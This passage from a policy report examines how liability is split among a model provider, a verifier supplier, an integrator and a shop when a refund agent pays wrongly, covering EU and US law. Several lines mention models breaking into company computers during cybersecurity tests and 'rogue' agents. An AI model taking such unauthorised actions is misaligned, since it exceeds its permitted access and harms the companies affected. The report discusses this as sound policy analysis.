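| Model provider | The new version reads some complaints differently | Announce the change and keep the old version available | Prompts, outputs and model versions |
| Verifier supplier | Its service was timing out | Add capacity or warn customers | Requests and response times |
| Integrator | Its code pays when the judge is silent | Change that default and pin the model | Proposals, verdicts and retries |
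| Shop | Rejections had almost stopped | Pause the agent | Payments, complaints and policy texts |

Any one of the four companies could have prevented this payment, so asking whose part would have stopped it does not single one out. The integrator looks most at fault, since paying when the judge returns no verdict is a bad default with any model and is easy to change. But the integrator's log shows only a payment without a verdict, and the provider's log shows only the version change, so somebody has to combine the logs to explain what happened. None of the four has an automatic right to see them all.

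Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each company in an AI supply chain usually sees and controls only the components it manages, while the effects of those components build on each other. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and another model writes a crisis response. A moment of stress leads to a formal report to the employer, although no single component has obviously broken down.

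Neumann and Singh find that audits tend to examine either the model or the finished application. A model audit would miss the integrator's default, while an application audit might catch the wrong refund without revealing why it happened. Publishing the model's weights would not solve this, because the software around the model could still be secret. Agents that choose their own tools make auditing harder, because the chain of suppliers can change from one request to the next. The paper supports its argument with a survey of audit methods but does not measure how often such cascades cause harm. However, the three overlapping changes behind the Claude Code decline took weeks to untangle, even though they happened inside a single company that had access to all the logs.

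### European duties for models and for systems

The EU's AI Act separates models from the systems built on them. It covers both providers that place AI systems on the market and those that place general-purpose models on the market (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

A model provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build systems on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. In the refund chain, the integrator receives this information, but the rule doesn't entitle the shop to it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic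 operations. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends separate duties for such models, arguing that their abilities can be dangerous whatever their intended use.

The duties for a system depend mostly on its use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate enough for its purpose. Paying refunds is not a high-risk use, so the integrator's main duty for the refund agent is to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

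A downstream company takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the shop used its refund agent to decide which customers could be trusted to pay in instalments, it would probably be assessing their creditworthiness. That would make the shop the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hadn't changed the model. The integrator, as the original provider, would have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. It could do so with a sentence in its terms, and the shop would then have to meet all of the provider's duties with much less help.

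The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. This requirement would cover a commercial verifier service, but not free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. A company that builds a high-risk system with a free guardrail library must therefore find out for itself what the library does when a check crashes.

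Many of these rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the EU's AI Office |
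| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The rules on taking over a provider's duties are part of the high-risk rules, so they are delayed too. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's enforcement date did not change.

### Why counting compute can miss a scaffold

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest, as a rule of thumb, that this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵, which very few could afford.

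A new scaffold involves no further training, so it counts as zero under this test, however much it changes what the model can do. Yet a specialised scaffold can more than triple a model's score on software repairs, and CSET notes that a compound system can perform entirely new tasks. Someone who publishes a scaffold that makes an ordinary model good at breaking into computer networks does not become a model provider, and the scaffold may not fit any category of high-risk system either.

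The original provider still has to assess systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks providers to test them with tools and scaffolding that realistic attackers could use. This helps, but the provider has to guess which scaffolds other people will build, and may hear about a new one only after somebody has used it.

The Commission could instead ask whether a change gives a system a dangerous new ability. That would be closer to the concern, but thousands of small companies might then have to run difficult tests to find out whether the rule applied to them, while compute is much easier to count. A reasonable compromise would keep the compute test for retrained models and require new tests of the original model when a scaffold reveals a large jump in ability.

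### Europe's new product liability rules

The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive covers who pays afterwards, and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes liability without fault, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness.

The directive counts software as a product. Software can also be a component of another product, as can a digital service that the product needs to work. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim against the makers of both. Either maker may have to pay the full amount and then recover a share from the other.

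The directive does not help with the wrong refund, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and only individuals can claim, not companies. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the integrator, and a customer wrongly refused a refund would rely on her rights against the shop.

Suppose instead that the same model controls a home heating system and starts a fire. The maker of the heating system is liable if the system was defective. The model provider may be liable too, but it has a defence if the defect came from the design of the heating system. The provider would probably argue that everyone knows models make mistakes, and that a sensible designer would have added a temperature limit. The injured person could answer that the model was much worse than the provider had said. Courts will have to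 decide when a model that is wrong one time in ten is "defective" and when it is just a poor choice for the job.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Unlike the compute test, this definition can cover a new scaffold. The company is not liable if it shows that the defect is in a part the change did not affect. This defence works well for a car with new brakes and an old faulty airbag, but less well when a new scaffold makes a model's harmless behaviour dangerous, because the scaffold changes the effect of that behaviour without changing the model's code.

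Makers stay responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, so a provider cannot always defend itself by saying that the model was fine on the day of sale. Records also matter, because a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not disclose it.

### American proposals at the end of 2026

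The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, and that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. For example, federal anti-hacking law generally applies only when somebody intentionally accesses a computer. If a model breaks into a company's computers during a test and no person meant it to, it is unclear whose intention counts.

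Members of Congress have proposed several answers, and none of them is law:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as reported by Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
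- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.

The SAFE AI Act's emphasis changed as its sponsors developed it. When they released an outline on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasised safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. By early December, the discussion draft included a liability regime that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls ambitious. The draft would also have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

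Two rival bills rely more on outside verification organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three bills place their main duties on the developers of frontier models, so they would mostly not cover an integrator that buys such a model.

A liability rule based on a model's actions has to define what counts as an action. When the refund agent pays the wrong person, the model only produces text, and the integrator's code sends the money. The provider could argue that its model took no action. That defence is much weaker if the same model operates a browser and clicks "pay" itself. Such a rule might therefore give providers an incentive to sell bare models and leave the risky connections to smaller companies.

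California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models has a test for such mixed cases. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. For the refund agent, a payment sent twice after a timeout would clearly be caused by the software. The misread complaint is harder to classify because the model made the mistake and the scaffold did not catch it.

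### Rival ways to divide responsibility

**The system builder is accountable.** The builder, or integrator, chose the parts, knows how they fit together and can refuse to buy a model that comes without adequate information. An injured person has one company to pursue, and the integrator can recover money from its suppliers through contracts. This approach fits naturally with assuring whole systems. It works badly when the integrator could not have found the fault. If the same sentence gets false claims past the agents of 5,000 shops, each integrator may have tested its own product reasonably well, and only the model provider could have noticed the pattern. A small integrator may also go bankrupt before it pays anyone, and a criminal who builds a scaffold around downloaded weights will try to avoid being sued.

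**Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should be accountable for it.** The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Society wants to minimise the total cost of accidents and precautions, so the law should put the cost of an accident on the party best placed to reduce that total. Suppose each of the 5,000 shops could block the troublesome sentence for $1,000, while the provider could retrain the model for $2 million. The shops would spend $5 million between them, so the provider should retrain the model. If only one shop used the model, that shop should block the sentence, because $1,000 is less than the cost of retraining.

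The European Union's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent already matches each party's duties to what it can do. Under the July regulation, a provider may not supply a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards can be inside the model, such as refusal training, or around it, such as filters. Providers that keep control of a system through a website could also be expected to follow up reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

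The cheapest-preventer rule is hard to apply when several parties could each have prevented the mistake at little cost, as in the wrong-refund case. It can also reward ignorance unless courts ask what a party should have known. A provider that never studies how its model handles complaints could otherwise say that it had no way to prevent the mistake.

One possible rule makes each company answer for its own part and give the others the information they need to do theirs. It suits failures caused by interactions between the parts, where the builder alone may lack the facts. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each paying according to its actual contribution. A 2026 Senate proposal described by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg would also allow joint liability,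 and would treat deployers who substantially modify a product as developers.

An "actual contribution" may be impossible to measure. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with soup. Once the ingredients are blended, a cook may not be able to tell which one made it taste wrong, and the fault may lie in the combination. If the refund happened only because four things failed at once, giving each company 25% of the blame would be simple but arbitrary. Shared duties can also leave nobody in charge of the whole, as with the teams of agents that built unsafe sepsis software.

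**The model provider is accountable.** The provider is the only company that can change the model for everyone, and it usually has the most money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the main argument, that liability encourages companies to look for risks and build protections before release. The case is strongest for catastrophes, where the victims have no contract with any of the companies involved and the damages could bankrupt an integrator. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable, with no proof of carelessness required, and would void contracts that make other companies cover the developers' losses.

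This rule is least fair when the failure depends on facts the provider could not have known, such as an unrecorded refund at the shop's returns desk. A provider that had to pay for such mistakes would raise its prices or forbid customers from using its model for payments. A similar objection applies to misuse. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools.

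### When one company supplies both

Many disputes over accountability disappear when one company makes both the model and the scaffold. That company can usually prevent a failure more cheaply than its customers can, and under the AI Act it has the duties of both system builder and model provider. The AI Office can then supervise the system as well as the model, and the July amendments expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

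A rule aimed only at models would not have covered the decline in Claude Code, for which Anthropic was responsible as the maker of the scaffold. A company that makes both the model and the scaffold can also move functions between them, and might put each one wherever the duty is lighter.

The company also controls the evidence. To its credit, Anthropic revised its account of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests to give the models a share of the blame, and published the revision. But under a law about models' unintended actions, whether the original or the revised account is accepted could decide who pays, and an outsider would depend on the company's own logs to challenge either one. Shared duties help little here because departments of the same company don't usually sue each other for information.

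For ordinary harms, it is probably best to let the injured person claim from the company they dealt with, and to let that company recover the money from whichever supplier failed to do its part. The customer then does not have to understand the scaffold. For harms to strangers, or harms that spread through thousands of systems, people also need a direct claim against the model provider. The shop's suppliers would have to accept this liability in their contracts, or legislators would have to stop them from excluding it. For purely financial losses like the wrong refund, Europe's new directive neither creates this liability nor stops suppliers from excluding it.

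### The records each company needs

Whichever rule applies, the companies need records that can be matched to one another. The simplest measure is a single reference number for each request, which all four companies store in their logs. Without it, it is hard to tell which of the several million prompts the provider answered that afternoon relate to the shop's $80 payment at 3:14 p.m.

The integrator needs the provider to tell it which model version answered, when that version will change and what weaknesses the provider has found. It also needs the verifier supplier to report the judge's error rates, which models' mistakes those rates were measured on, and when the service was unavailable. The shop needs the integrator to explain what happens when each check fails, and it needs access to the proposals the checks rejected. Shops also need to report wrong refunds upstream, including the ones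 that cost only $80, because otherwise the provider cannot learn that its model misreads complaints about sound.

The companies must keep the records long enough to be useful. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the shop reconciles its accounts every two months, the evidence may be gone before anyone notices a problem. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a general minimum of six months.

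The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that disclosure makes it easier for people to bring claims, but also helps developers and deployers show that their processes were defensible. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have gone further by giving developers conditional protection from lawsuits in return for transparency (VentureBeat, 2025). That would encourage disclosure, but injured people might learn what went wrong and still receive no compensation.

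Publishing the safety prompts and logs in full would be a mistake, because the details of a safety prompt can help people get around it and the logs contain customers' messages. Neumann and Singh suggest selective disclosure. An independent auditor with access to all four sets of logs could trace the $80 from the changed model through the silent judge to the payment, while each company saw only what it needed to fix its own part. The four companies would have to agree to this access in their contracts before the first refund, because each would have a reason to refuse after a large loss.
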